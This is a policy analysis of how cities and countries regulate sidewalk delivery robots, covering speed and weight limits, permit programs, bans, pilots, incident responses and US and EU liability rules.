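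California's cities have more freedom because of a gap in state regulation. Shmerling reported that robots were legal in Los Angeles until the city had its own program. Los Angeles, Santa Monica and West Hollywood now regulate the robots, while a Glendale councilmember said Burbank and Pasadena do not permit them. Culver City approved a one-year pilot in August 2026, with terms to be set in agreements with the operators, according to Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (2026).

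Cities can write rules that suit their own sidewalks, but pedestrians used to the robots in one city may not expect them to travel at different speeds and wait in different places a few blocks away. A statewide rule is more predictable, but it applies the same speed limit to a wide suburban path and a crowded downtown sidewalk. A state could set upper limits and let cities set lower ones, which would keep most of the benefits of both approaches.

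### Speed, weight and width

Estonia, Japan and South Korea set their limits nationally. The table compares them with rules from three US jurisdictions. The last column shows a robot's kinetic energy at the maximum permitted weight and speed, which determines how hard a collision can be. For comparison, an 80 kg adult walking at 1.4 m/s has about 80 joules.

| Place | Sidewalk speed limit | Weight limit | Energy at both limits |
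| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | 3 mph | None | No upper limit |
| Estonia | 6 km/h (3.7 mph) | 50 kg | 70 J |
| Japan | 6 km/h (3.7 mph) | None, but a size limit | No upper limit |
| Los Angeles | 5 mph | 100 lb (45 kg) | 110 J |
| South Korea, lightest class | 15 km/h (9.3 mph) | 100 kg | 870 J |
| South Korea, middle class | 10 km/h (6.2 mph) | 230 kg | 890 J |
| South Korea, heaviest class | 5 km/h (3.1 mph) | 500 kg | 480 J |
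| Pennsylvania | 12 mph | 550 lb (249 kg) without cargo | 3,600 J |

South Korea's limits make the most physical sense because heavier robots must go slower, which keeps their kinetic energy below about 900 joules. Pennsylvania's limits allow 32 times as much kinetic energy as Los Angeles's. The 150-pound Avride robot that bumped into a pedestrian in Philadelphia would exceed Los Angeles's weight limit.

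These limits make collisions milder and give everyone more time to react. They don't help when the robot is stopped or barely moving. The robot that knocked down Trudy Perez in Tempe was reversing at low speed, and the one on the Pittsburgh curb ramp wasn't moving at all.

A robot's width affects whether a wheelchair can get past, but neither California city limits it. Japan limits it to 70 cm and South Korea to 80 cm. A city that already limits weight could add a width limit in one line.

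### Where robots may go, and how many

San Francisco keeps delivery robots away from most pedestrians. The Public Works Code's *Autonomous Delivery Devices on Sidewalks* allows only testing, and only in districts zoned for production, design and repair, on streets that are not on the city's list of high-injury corridors. The sidewalk must have an effective width of six feet or otherwise leave a path for people with disabilities. Each company may test up to three robots, and the city allows no more than nine in total.

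Los Angeles lets delivery robots work among crowds but restricts where they may wait. *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021), from the city's transportation department (LADOT), bars them from stopping at sidewalk corners, crosswalks, curb ramps, bus stops and shelters, parklets, disabled parking zones and red curbs. Elsewhere they may stand for up to an hour if they leave room for pedestrians. After that the stop counts as parking, which the rules forbid on sidewalks.

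This list covers several of the failures described in earlier sections, including the blocked ramp in Pittsburgh and possibly the robot that tripped a man running for a bus. But it only restricts where robots wait, so it would not have kept out the two that were driving when they broke bus shelters in Chicago. Railroad tracks are missing from the list, although trains have hit robots on the tracks in Oregon and Miami. A rule-maker could add tracks and forbid robots from driving through shelters.

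A rule about where robots may wait can't prevent a mapping error like the one Starship blamed in Pittsburgh, but it gives the operator a list to check its maps against beforehand and the city a clear violation to act on afterward.

Fleet caps limit how many robots a city has, but often not how many end up on one block. LADOT's rules let each operator base up to 75 robots in each of three neighborhood council areas, plus up to three more areas that score low on the city's equity index, for a total of 450. This cap doesn't limit where the robots travel. Fisher reports that Serve had deployed 500 robots across 40 Los Angeles neighborhoods by spring 2026, up from two neighborhoods in 2023. LADOT's general manager can raise the cap, so Serve may have had permission for more than 450, or it may have based some robots outside the city.

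The cluster of Coco robots that ABC7 Chicago covered in September 2026 would have complied with a 75-robot cap. San Francisco's code addresses clustering more directly by letting the public works director set a minimum distance between robots and a maximum number in one area. Los Angeles can create special zones with their own fleet caps. Either city could use its power to cap the number of robots on a block.

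### Supervisors, lights and sounds

San Francisco requires a human operator within 30 feet of the robot for the whole test. An employee walking at 1.4 m/s covers that distance in 6.5 seconds, soon enough to move a robot off a ramp before most walk signals end. In Los Angeles, the company has two hours after the city notifies it to deal with a broken or badly parked robot. The San Francisco rule makes sense only for testing, which is all the city allows, because a delivery business gains nothing from a robot that needs an employee who could carry the food.

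LADOT asks applicants for training certificates for remote supervision and for the names and locations of all remote operators. It sets no maximum number of robots per supervisor and no maximum time to answer a robot's request for help, though both determine how long a stuck robot stays in the way. These limits would be easy to add because operators already log both figures.

Los Angeles requires front and rear lights that people can see from 300 feet at night. These lights, termed "always-on" in the rules, have to stay lit for only 90 seconds after a robot stops during a trip. A robot that breaks down could therefore go dark on an unlit sidewalk long before anyone has to collect it. San Francisco also requires a warning noise loud enough for nearby pedestrians and cyclists to hear, while Los Angeles instead requires a sign in raised letters and braille.

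Neither city requires a robot to signal its turns, as cars have had to do for decades, or to show whether it has detected someone. A city may reasonably hesitate to prescribe a particular signal while experiments conflict on which one works, but it could require operators to test their signals on strangers and submit the results.

### Insurance and incident reports

Both cities require at least $1 million of general liability insurance per event, and both make the operator cover claims against the city. Los Angeles also requires $1 million of umbrella insurance, which pays once the first policy runs out. A robot can hurt people it never touches, so claims could be much larger than for one cut elbow, for which these minimums seem generous. If an operator with only the Los Angeles minimums caused a collision like the one in Tallinn, $2 million split among nine passengers would be about $222,000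 each, which might not cover one serious spinal injury.

Insurance pays people after they are hurt, and only if they know whom to claim from. LADOT's rules require a phone number on every robot but don't require the operator to give an injured person its insurer's details.

The reporting duties differ more.

| What operators must report | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions | With street furniture, vehicles or people | With "any form of traffic or property" |
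| Malfunctions | Yes | Only through maintenance logs |
| Public complaints | Yes | Through the city's 311 system |
| Theft, vandalism or tampering | Yes | Yes, and hacking too |
| Time, distance and route | Yes, through location data | Yes, for each delivery |
| Near misses and emergency stops | Not listed | Not listed |

Los Angeles's collision reporting rules are weak because, although pedestrians may count as "traffic", an operator could take the word to mean only vehicles and not report that its robot had knocked someone down. The same rules let LADOT change the speed limit in response to "collision and injury data", which it may not be receiving. The list of required reports is open-ended, so LADOT could fix this by explicitly asking operators to report injuries.

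Los Angeles collects good exposure data by requiring operators to connect to a standard city data feed that reports where their vehicles are and what they are doing. But LADOT treats data on individual robots as confidential and exempts it from public records requests. Police need a subpoena, a court order or some other legal requirement to see it. These privacy protections are sensible because a delivery route ends at someone's home, but they would still allow the city to publish monthly totals of miles, hours and collisions, from which anyone could calculate a collision rate.

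### Fees and penalties

Los Angeles charges an operator $10,000 a year for up to 50 robots and $20,000 for any number above that, so the annual fee per robot is $392 for a fleet of 51 and $44 for a fleet of 450. West Hollywood's advertising share alone comes to $1,460 per robot per year.

Companies in Los Angeles pay no additional annual fees for robots beyond their 51st, regardless of how those robots affect the sidewalk. Hernandez (2025), in a motion to the Los Angeles City Council, asked the department to consider per-trip fees, utilization fees and a tiered advertising charge. A per-trip fee would cover deliveries but not time spent waiting. An hourly fee for time on the sidewalk would encourage operators to send robots out only when they have orders, which is also when residents benefit.

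Penalties work best when a city can use them for small violations. LADOT can suspend or revoke a permit or reduce an operator's fleet, but its rules contain no ordinary fine for a robot left on a curb ramp. The city also requires a bond of $100 per robot to pay for removing badly parked ones. San Francisco's penalties start low enough that an inspector can use them without putting an operator out of business: fines of $100, $200 and $500 for repeated infractions, civil penalties of up to $500 a day, and administrative penalties of up to $1,000 a day for each violation.

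### Toronto's ban

Toronto banned the robots in December 2021 in response to Ontario's proposal for a ten-year pilot that would let towns allow small delivery vehicles on sidewalks at up to 10 km/h. According to Smart Cities Connect, the proposal required each robot to display a name and contact details, have audible signals, lights, brakes and insurance, and yield to pedestrians.

The Toronto Accessibility Advisory Committee's *Automated Micro-Utility Devices* (2021) recommended banning the devices from sidewalks and cycle tracks, including parking or leaving them there. The ban covered machines that are not muscle-powered, are automated or remotely controlled, and do not carry passengers. City staff drafted fines of $150.

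Disability organizations called for the ban. March of Dimes Canada's *Automated Micro-Utility Devices* (2021) urged the council to support it. David Lepofsky, chair of the disability group AODA Alliance, argued that sidewalks are public property built for pedestrians and that private companies' robots should not make them less safe. A local startup's letter to the council, *Robots Improve Accessibility. Regulate Them, Don't Ban Them* (2021), opposed a ban. Tiny Mile, whose remotely driven pink robots had delivered in the city since September 2020, took them off the streets before the vote and offered to work with disability groups.

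Accounts differ on when the ban was supposed to end. Carey (2021), in *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots*, says it would last until a provincial pilot was in place. AODA Alliance's *Important Victory! Toronto City Council Today Banned Robots from Sidewalks* (2021) describes it as pending consultation and a staff study in the first half of 2022. The council also told the head of transportation services to consult robot makers, disabled residents and the police and to report back. The difference matters because a study would, at least in principle, teach the city something before the ban ended, and a provincial pilot might not.

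Toronto's ban is probably still in force. A rule in a municipal code normally lasts until a council changes it, and CBS News' coverage of Chicago's robots lists the ban without mentioning a repeal. This evidence is thin, so a company planning to operate in Toronto should check the current text of chapters 886 and 950 of the code, where the city placed the rules.

Toronto has no regulatory control, however, over a pilot in which the car-parts company Magna is testing driverless delivery vehicles on the city's roads, according to Now Toronto's *Torontonians react to new driverless delivery vehicles set to roll out*. City staff recommended reporting on the pilot's findings by the end of 2026. The city has kept out a sidewalk robot that carried 5 kg at about 4 km/h, but it could only comment on much larger vehicles that share the road with cyclists.

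### Chicago's deadline

Chicago's transportation department wanted to use its pilot to learn whether robots could "safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022). The ordinance defined the devices and made it illegal to run them without a permit or outside set zones. It used the city's Emerging Business Permit, which lasts two years and cannot be renewed. The business and transportation departments manage the terms together.

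The city's timetable left little time to answer the question. Coco got its license in November 2024 and the permit was due to expire in May 2025, so robots would have been on sidewalks for only about six months of the original period. McDevitt reported on a proposal that month to add two years to the supposedly non-renewable permit. The council evidently agreed, because the business department now says the pilot will end after May 2027 unless the council acts. In 2022 the department's commissioner expected the city to assess the pilot partway through, Supply Chain Dive reported.

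The deadline is the best part of Chicago's design. The robots must stop unless the council acts, so the companies and their supporters have to persuade a majority to let them continue, whereas in Los Angeles the robots keep running by default. But a deadline works only if the council has evidence to vote on, and there is no public answer to either half of the city's question. Injury reports don't show how many orders would otherwise have gone by car, and they leave out most of the inconvenience.

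The city could still collect the evidence before May 2027. It could ask the delivery apps for their figures on earlier car trips, and its staff could watch a dozen busy blocks for a few hours each and count how often someone had to stop or step off the sidewalk.

### Los Angeles's ordinance

Delivery robots were operating in Los Angeles before the city had rules for them. LAist reported that about 35 were in San Pedro and Venice when the city council voted to explore a pilot. LADOT wrote its rules in 2021, and Ordinance 187715 took effect on January 23, 2023.

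Los Angeles requires delivery robot operators to get a permit and follow LADOT's rules, and an operator that breaks them can lose its permit or part of its fleet (City of Los Angeles, 2023). The ordinance defines a delivery device as "automated or remotely piloted", so a company can't avoid the rules by having a person control the robot remotely. LADOT, the police and the Bureau of Street Services may all enforce the ordinance.

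Leaving the details to LADOT lets it respond to a new hazard, such as glass shelters, without waiting for a council vote, but it also lets the program grow without further council review. In a September 2025 motion, Hernandez noted that the city had not reassessed the pilot's outcomes or fees since adopting the ordinance. Hernandez asked for a review of the permits, how operators deploy their robots and who should enforce the rules. The question about enforcement suggests that sharing it among three agencies wasn't working well. A month later, the Los Angeles City Council's Transportation Committee (2025) backed the request for a review.

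In June 2026, the Los Angeles City Council also told its engineers to look into using the robots' data to manage city property (*Adopted Budget Recommendation*, 2026). The data could help find broken sidewalks, but the robots' collision records deserve at least as much attention.

### Whether Glendale ever stopped its robots

Glendale had no rules for delivery robots when its council debated them on March 31, 2026. One member had seen a robot with a missing wheel blocking an accessible ramp. The council voted 3–2, and several headlines announced a halt. Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots* reports that the council passed a moratorium. It also quotes a statement from Serve, which said it was disappointed by the "decision to pause operations" and was moving robots to nearby parts of Los Angeles. However, Fisher reported the following month that the council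 had drafted a moratorium but not yet passed it.

The council's later votes support Fisher. Despite its headline, Butcher's *Delivery Robots Halted in the City* describes a vote to "bring back" a moratorium, which in council business usually means telling staff to prepare a measure for a later vote. In July the council "did not adopt an immediate moratorium", according to Butcher's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*. Ardy Kassakhian, by then mayor, introduced one at that meeting, which he probably would not have needed to do if one had been in force.

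Serve's delivery figures also show that its robots kept working. The company reported over 17,000 deliveries in Glendale in the spring and 20,000 by the July meeting. Some robots may have left, as Serve said, but the 3–2 vote in March does not seem to have legally stopped any of them.

California's general rules also make it hard for a divided council to stop something immediately. An ordinance normally needs two readings and takes effect 30 days after the council adopts it. An urgency ordinance can take effect at once but needs a four-fifths vote, or four members of a five-member council. Glendale has its own charter, which can differ, but three votes would probably not have been enough for an immediate halt.

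By July the majority had changed, and the council voted 3–2 for a pilot, with Kassakhian and Vartan Gharpetian against. Ara Najarian, who had opposed the moratorium, was no longer on the council. Dan Brotman wanted the robots "regulated but not banned", and Elen Asatryan opposed a moratorium. Brotman or Asatryan, or both, must have voted with the majority in March, because Kassakhian and Gharpetian had only two votes.

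City staff had proposed a one-year trial in a limited area, with 25 robots for each of the two operators. Most council members wanted the trial to run citywide so that all businesses could take part. Members also suggested a speed limit, a ban on dangerous cargo and a link to the city's app for reporting problems. The detailed framework still had to come back for review, so the council's July vote set a direction but no enforceable conditions.

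Glendale staff surveyed 38 businesses. Thirteen restaurants used the robots and rated their usefulness 7.5 out of 10, while several shops that didn't use them worried about pedestrian safety and crowding. The survey helps show whether restaurants want the service, but not how the robots affect people on the sidewalk. The easiest way to find that out would have been to run the robots in only half of downtown and compare complaints and blocked paths between the two halves, but a citywide pilot doesn't allow that comparison.

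### San Francisco's long test

San Francisco first proposed banning sidewalk delivery robots, then chose a permit program instead. The title of the Board of Supervisors' *Requiring a Permit for Testing of Autonomous Delivery Devices on Sidewalks* (2017) still shows the original word "Prohibiting" crossed out. An advocate at the pedestrian group Walk SF called the compromise "not a perfect solution" but the strongest set of rules in the country, according to KTVU's *SF's Proposed ban on delivery robots dropped in favor of permit program*.

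In practice, the permit is close to a ban. The applicant must post notices on the route for 20 days and go through a public hearing. Anyone can then appeal to the Board of Supervisors for $300, and the robots may not run during the appeal, which can take up to 90 days. The permit lasts 180 days and can be extended twice, by 90 days each time. Wessling reports that Postmates' robot division, now Serve, received the first permit in 2019. San Francisco Public Works' *Application for Revocable Temporary Occupancy Permit* (2025) still includes the limits of three robots and 3 mph.

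San Francisco gives neighbors a say before the robots arrive, which Glendale and Chicago did not. But a test with three robots reveals little about injuries. Moving at 3 mph for six hours a day, they would cover 13,500 miles in 250 working days. Chicago's records for 2025 show one injured pedestrian in about 29,000 miles. At that rate, a San Francisco test would have a 63% chance of ending with no injuries.

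### Whether any pilot has shown that robots are safe

The most detailed published findings come from Kiwibot's pilots in Pittsburgh and three other places. Those pilots were small, used slow robots and ended in 2021 or soon after. The larger programs have published less. Los Angeles had not assessed its pilot by September 2025, and Josh Robertson was still petitioning Chicago for its safety findings in March 2026. San Francisco's public works department had to report its findings and recommendations to the city's supervisors within a year of the first permit, but it is unclear whether it ever did.

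Cities nevertheless cite each other's programs as evidence of success. In 2022, six months before Los Angeles's ordinance took effect, Chicago announced that robots had "rolled out successfully" in Los Angeles, Washington and Pittsburgh. Glendale's staff studied neighboring cities' rules when they wrote their own proposal. Copying a rule is sensible if someone has checked that it works. Otherwise a weak clause, such as the one on collisions with "traffic or property", can spread from city to city.

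To show with 95% confidence that robots injure someone less than once per 100,000 miles, a city needs 300,000 miles without an injury. Chicago's robots would take ten years to cover that distance at their 2025 pace. A hundred robots each travelling 10 miles a day could do it in 300 days, but a cautious city would not start with that many. Cities could pool their records if they all defined an injury the same way and published the miles their robots travel.

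They could also count blocked paths, which happen more often. If a robot blocked someone's path once every 80 miles, roughly the rate that Chicago's petition reports would imply, even San Francisco's 13,500 miles would include about 170 cases. That is enough to compare two routes or two versions of the software. The count would leave out injuries but cover the harm that wheelchair users complain about most.

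### Bans against pilots

Only a ban covers every possible failure, including those nobody has thought of. It also protects people who get nothing from the robots and can't easily avoid them. In Toronto, the people asking for a ban were largely those who would have borne the risk, while the benefits of cheaper deliveries and a local industry would mostly have gone to others. That seems a good reason to make companies prove their case before they can operate.

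The argument for a pilot is that a city that bans robots can't learn how its residents react to them. Researchers can measure braking on a private lot, but not what a crowd of commuters does around a stopped robot outside a station. A ban may also send some orders back to cars, though nobody knows how many. Cars injure far more people than delivery robots are known to have injured.

Permits and bans both fail when nobody has to produce the evidence. Toronto attached a study to its ban, and Chicago and Los Angeles attached reports to their permits, but years later residents still have no published injury rate. In the meantime, a ban at least leaves the sidewalk as it was, while a pilot with no evaluation lets the company operate as it wanted and puts bystanders at risk.

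On this evidence, a city with narrow, crowded sidewalks and no staff to watch the robots has good reason to ban them until another city publishes results. A city that can spare an inspector and an analyst will learn more from a pilot, if it writes four things into the permit before the first robot arrives:

- an end date after which the robots stop unless the council votes to continue;
- the count of injuries and blocked paths per hour that would end the pilot early;
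- monthly publication of those counts, with miles and hours;
- a comparison area without robots.

A moratorium is useful mainly when robots are already on the streets and the city has no rules at all, as in Glendale. It needs an end date and a named official who must bring draft rules to the council by then. Otherwise it may become a ban that nobody decided on. The threat of a moratorium can also be enough to get companies to work with the city. Brotman told LAist that Serve had never contacted Glendale's council before its robots appeared, but within four months of the city's March vote, the company was describing itself to the council as a "responsible and collaborative partner".

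## Responding after an incident

A permit can require an operator to report an incident within a day, but it can do little about the first ten minutes, when someone may be lying beside the robot and the only employee who has noticed may be monitoring it from another city. Operators have to decide beforehand what that employee will do and what the company will do in the following weeks.

### The first hour

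After a collision, the robot has to stop and stay where it is. On October 22, 2025, an Avride robot rolled into a bike lane in Jersey City, New Jersey, in front of cyclist Conor Shannon. He flew over his handlebars and regained consciousness as people were helping him into an ambulance. He had a concussion and a broken collarbone, according to Newsweek's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee* (2026). The OECD monitor lists very similar injuries for a cyclist in Los Angeles, so that entry may actually describe this crash. In News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (2026), witness Sarah Ahern says the robot soon tried to turn and finish its delivery. She blocked it with her leg and took photographs, and then it drove on.

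A robot may leave the scene of a collision without anyone having decided that it should. Route-planning software treats a fallen cyclist as an obstacle and steers around him unless a separate check detects the collision. A motion sensor alone is a poor check, because hitting a person can jolt the robot less than dropping off a ledge. A 68 kg robot that bumps into an 80 kg pedestrian at 1 m/s changes speed by about 0.5 m/s, while the same robot lands at about 1 m/s after a 5 cm drop. Combining motion-sensor and camera data would be safer. If the robot detects a bump while someone is within arm's reach, it should stop until a supervisor has watched the video.

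If a robot is in a traffic lane or on railroad tracks after an incident, the supervisor should move it to the nearest safe spot and keep it there until the police arrive or say they aren't coming. Starship's robot in Tallinn reportedly moved to a safe spot but left before the police arrived.

Next, the injured person needs help. A US supervisor who dials 911 usually reaches the dispatch center nearest the caller, which may be hundreds of miles from the robot. Operators therefore need a direct number for the emergency center in each area they serve. The published accounts of the Jersey City and Tempe incidents mention help from bystanders and a colleague, but they don't mention a supervisor calling an ambulance or speaking to anyone through the robot.

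In Tempe, Starship offered Trudy Perez promo codes along with its insurance information. The offer was tactless and could also have weakened her legal position. Many US delivery apps make customers agree to private arbitration, so opening an account to redeem a code might give the company an argument against a jury trial.

The operator should call the police and the city the same day, partly because the city can warn other companies. Coco's robot broke a Chicago bus shelter about 40 hours after Serve's did. A warning to every operator on the first evening to keep away from shelters might have prevented the second crash. If city officials first learn of a crash from a viral video, the operator did not notify them soon enough. Operators do contact the police readily when someone harms a robot. 404 Media reported that Starship first asked the police not to charge a student who stole one of its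 robots, then asked them to arrest him. He faced a felony charge.

Before the robot goes back to work, staff should copy its camera video, raw sensor data, motor commands, and software and map versions. They should also save the supervisor's commands, the video as it appeared on the supervisor's screen, and the delay on the connection. These records are easy to forget because they are usually on a different system.

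### Finding the cause and changing the fleet

Engineers often look for a cause by feeding the recorded sensor data back into the same version of the software to see whether it repeats the mistake, then changing one thing at a time. For the Tallinn collision, they could blank out the illuminated advertisement and see whether the software then reads the signal correctly. Before they send a corrected version to the fleet, they should run it on recordings of thousands of ordinary trips, because a fix for one traffic light may make robots brake unnecessarily elsewhere. Replay requires the raw sensor data. If the company kept only the software's list of detected objects, the record won't include a pedestrian the software missed.

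Some causes take longer to find than others. Starship blamed a mapping error the day after its robot blocked a curb ramp in Pittsburgh, which is plausible because someone can check a map in an hour. Serve explained the West Hollywood collision within 18 days, and both companies had explained the Chicago shelter crashes by early May, about six weeks after they happened. Until a company knows the cause, it can protect people by restricting where its robots travel.

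Companies that respond poorly to an incident often keep making safety claims that the incident calls into question. After the shelter crash, Serve said its robots had completed hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 "without a single serious incident", according to Newsweek. By then, a Serve robot had collided with Mark Chaney's mobility scooter, and the company had processed a claim for a man who said he needed stitches after tripping over another robot. In May 2026, nearly seven months after the crash in Jersey City, Avride still claimed on its website that collisions with people were "out of the question".

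The last step is to publish the time, place and cause of the incident, how many robots had the same fault, the fix, and the date the whole fleet received it. Operators have mostly explained incidents to reporters in a few sentences, and none appears to have released its logs or an outside investigator's report.

### How the responses compare

A dash in the table means that published accounts mention nothing of the kind, which is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

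| Response | Pittsburgh curb ramp, Starship, 2019 | Tempe fall, Starship, 2023 | West Hollywood scooter, Serve, 2025 | Jersey City cyclist, Avride, 2025 | Chicago shelter, Serve, 2026 | Chicago shelter, Coco, 2026 | Tallinn bus, Starship, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apology | Yes | Promo codes | "Regret" | Good wishes | Yes, and an advertisement | — | — |
| Payment for damage | — | Insurer's details offered | — | — | Agreed within days | Agreed within days | — |
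| Software change | Maps corrected | — | Promised | — | Slower near shelters | Supervisors retrained instead | Promised |
| Rerouting | Waiting places moved | — | — | — | — | Shelters off limits | Away from the junction |
| Dispute of the victim's account | No | Yes, in court | In part | No comment | Nobody hurt | Nobody hurt | Over leaving the scene |
| Suspension of service | Four days, by the university | — | — | — | — | — | — |
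| Publication of cause | Next day | A disputed reason, in 2024 | Within 18 days | None by May 2026 | Within six weeks | Within six weeks | Within days |

Companies agreed within days to pay for both broken shelters, while none of the people hurt in the other cases is known to have been paid. That doesn't prove the companies were less willing to pay injured people. The shelter glass had a price and a single owner, the advertising company JCDecaux, and the city had said Serve and Coco were responsible for the cost. The cost of an injury may take years to determine, and settlements are usually private. Serve did process the Chicago man's claim.

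Companies have a legal reason to be more open about property damage than about injuries. US courts generally let claimants quote a company's own statements against it. GRASP Lab reports that Serve's chief executive said "We made a mistake and we own it" about the damaged shelter. Serve could say this because the admission could cost it little more than the repair. However, claimants generally can't use a later repair or software change to prove that the company was at fault. Legal caution can therefore explain why Avride hasn't commented on the Jersey City incident, but it's no reason to delay fixing a robot.

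The two injury cases in which people turned to lawyers, in Tempe and Jersey City, are also the only two without a full public explanation. Companies may go quiet once they expect a lawsuit, or people may hire lawyers because they get no explanation, but seven incidents are too few to tell which. The university, not the operator, made the only decision to halt a whole local service.

### Who can be liable in the United States

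A bystander may have a claim against several parties, on different grounds.

| Party | Usual ground | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Careless supervision, routing or maintenance | Showing what the software or supervisor did |
| Maker | Defective design, manufacture or warnings | Proving the defect, usually through experts |
| Delivery app | Carelessness in choosing or directing the operator | Companies usually don't answer for independent contractors |
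| Restaurant | Staff put the robot somewhere dangerous | It rarely controls a sidewalk robot |
| City | It knew of a danger and left it | Legal immunity for many permit decisions |

To prove negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a real loss. An employer is normally liable for its remote supervisors' mistakes. A restaurant, hotel or hospital that runs its own indoor robots is in the operator's position and owes its guests reasonably safe premises.

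A strict product liability claim requires proof of a defect, but not of carelessness. Depending on the state, courts ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary person would expect, or whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. Perez's lawyers could argue that a robot that reverses without checking behind itself is defective under either test. Starship might reply that strict liability developed around companies that sell or lease products, and that it never sold the robot. That argument would be much weaker for a maker that supplies robots to other operators.

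Starship argues in court that Perez's own negligence, earlier injuries and a third party caused her harm, according to Liz Carey's *Can You Believe It?* (2026). Companies usually have to raise such defenses early or lose them, so raising them doesn't show how strong they are. The third-party defense could still reduce what Starship owes, because Arizona juries can assign part of the blame to someone outside the lawsuit, and each defendant pays only its own share. If the jury put 40% of the blame on the driver of the car that Starship says its robot had detected, Perez couldn't collect that 40% from Starship.

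In Austin, a cyclist is seeking up to $250,000 from Avride over a collision with one of its robots on September 10, 2024, according to Hoodline (2025). Avride denied every allegation, as defendants in Texas routinely do at the start of a lawsuit, and US 105 reports that the company also blamed the cyclist. If a jury set the damages at $250,000 and found the cyclist 30% at fault, the award would be $175,000. At 60%, it would be zero, because Texas bars anyone more than half at fault from recovering damages. Arizona has no such bar, so the award there would be $100,000.

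State traffic rules also affect who is blamed. In Arizona, robots have the rights and duties of pedestrians. According to KFYO, Avride's spokeswoman said its Austin robots aren't technically pedestrians and must give way to people, bicycles and cars. The cyclist's lawyers could quote her to argue that the robot should have waited.

Claims against a city often fail because they are filed too late. New Jersey normally requires notice to a public body within 90 days, so Shannon's deadline was January 20, 2026. His lawyer plans to sue Uber and Avride. News 12 reported in a headline that Shannon had already sued, but four days later the lawyer told Newsweek that he hadn't filed yet.

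### Why both sides need the video and logs

Investigators can use the logs to determine whether a supervisor, the software or the injured person was at fault. The case is mostly about negligence if a supervisor steered the robot into someone, and mostly about a defect if the software did. The company also needs the logs to defend itself, for example to prove that its robot didn't reverse.

Perez has an advantage over most claimants because the garage's security cameras filmed her fall. Police said the video confirmed her account, according to The Verge's *You might get offered promo codes* (2024). In other cases, the operator may hold the only recording and may delete footage on a schedule. US courts expect a company to keep relevant evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit, and a judge may let jurors assume that footage it deliberately destroyed would have hurt its case. An injured person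 should write to the operator within days, give the time, the place and the robot's name or number, and ask it to keep all evidence. Ahern's photographs could help identify the robot in Jersey City.

Shannon's lawyer expects discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, to show that Avride uses public streets to collect the data it needs to make its robots safer. Even if that is true, it wouldn't prove that this robot was unsafe that evening. The public may learn nothing from discovery, because judges often let companies keep technical records confidential and most cases settle.

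Companies also face lawsuits for recording too much. The two Chicago biometric suits accuse Coco and Serve of scanning customers' faces and hands without consent, according to Smooth Jazz JJZ's *Delivery Robots Allegedly Scan Customers And Collect Biometric Data, Lawsuits Claim* (2026). An operator could avoid some of that risk by not running face or hand recognition, and it could still keep video of a collision.

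### Product liability and machinery rules in Europe

A new European Union product liability directive, 2024/2853, will soon make it easier to get such evidence. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older robots, including the one in Tallinn, stay under the 1985 directive, which requires the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them.

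The EU's new product liability directive counts software as a product. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The maker is also liable for faults that its later software updates introduce. If the maker is outside the EU, as with Pudu's and Keenon's restaurant robots, the claimant can sue the importer. An operator that only runs the robots can still be liable under national law.

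A product is defective if it doesn't provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect". The test is what the public may reasonably expect, not what one bystander predicted. A robot that reverses into a person would probably fail this test. A robot that stops abruptly on a narrow sidewalk is a harder case, because most people would want it to stop.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from January 20, 2027. It excludes road vehicles that need the same approval as cars, but sidewalk robots are too slow to fall in that group. Autonomous machines that work outside an enclosed zone, such as on a sidewalk, must carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles. Safety systems that use self-evolving machine learning need an outside assessment and must keep records of their safety decisions for a year. Makers may argue that a model that stops learning before release isn't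 "self-evolving".

If a claimant shows that a robot lacked a safety feature the regulation requires to prevent the kind of injury they suffered, the court presumes a defect under the directive. Britain, where Starship also operates, has left the EU and still uses its 1987 act, which is closer to the old rules.

### The federal duty to report crashes

Self-driving car companies in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but this requirement doesn't cover ordinary sidewalk robots. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

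| What happened | Report due |
| --- | --- |
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, a pedestrian or cyclist struck, an air bag deployed or a vehicle towed | Within five days of learning of it |
| Lesser crashes, such as hitting an object | By the 15th of the next month |

A company that fails to report can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million after its reports left out that one of its cars had dragged an injured pedestrian.

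The order applies only to "motor vehicles", meaning those made primarily for public roads. In a 2001 letter, NHTSA compared battery-powered sidewalk devices that would go slower than 20 mph to motorized wheelchairs and said they wouldn't be motor vehicles. It added that it would reconsider if people could license them for roads or many people used them there. The *Automated Delivery Vehicles and Devices Whitepaper* from AAMVA, the association of US motor vehicle administrators, also says that a personal delivery device isn't a motor vehicle.

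The order also binds only the companies that NHTSA has served with it. These include Avride, which runs robotaxis, and Nuro, whose 25 mph delivery robot was built for roads and needed an exemption from NHTSA safety standards. Starship, Serve, Coco and DoorDash aren't among them. AZ Big Media reports that DoorDash's robot, Dot, uses sidewalks, bike lanes and neighborhood streets, which makes it a borderline case. DoorDash says its top speed is 20 mph. Under a long-standing policy, NHTSA hasn't treated vehicles with an unusual shape and a top speed of 20 mph or less as motor vehicles, even if they use the road.

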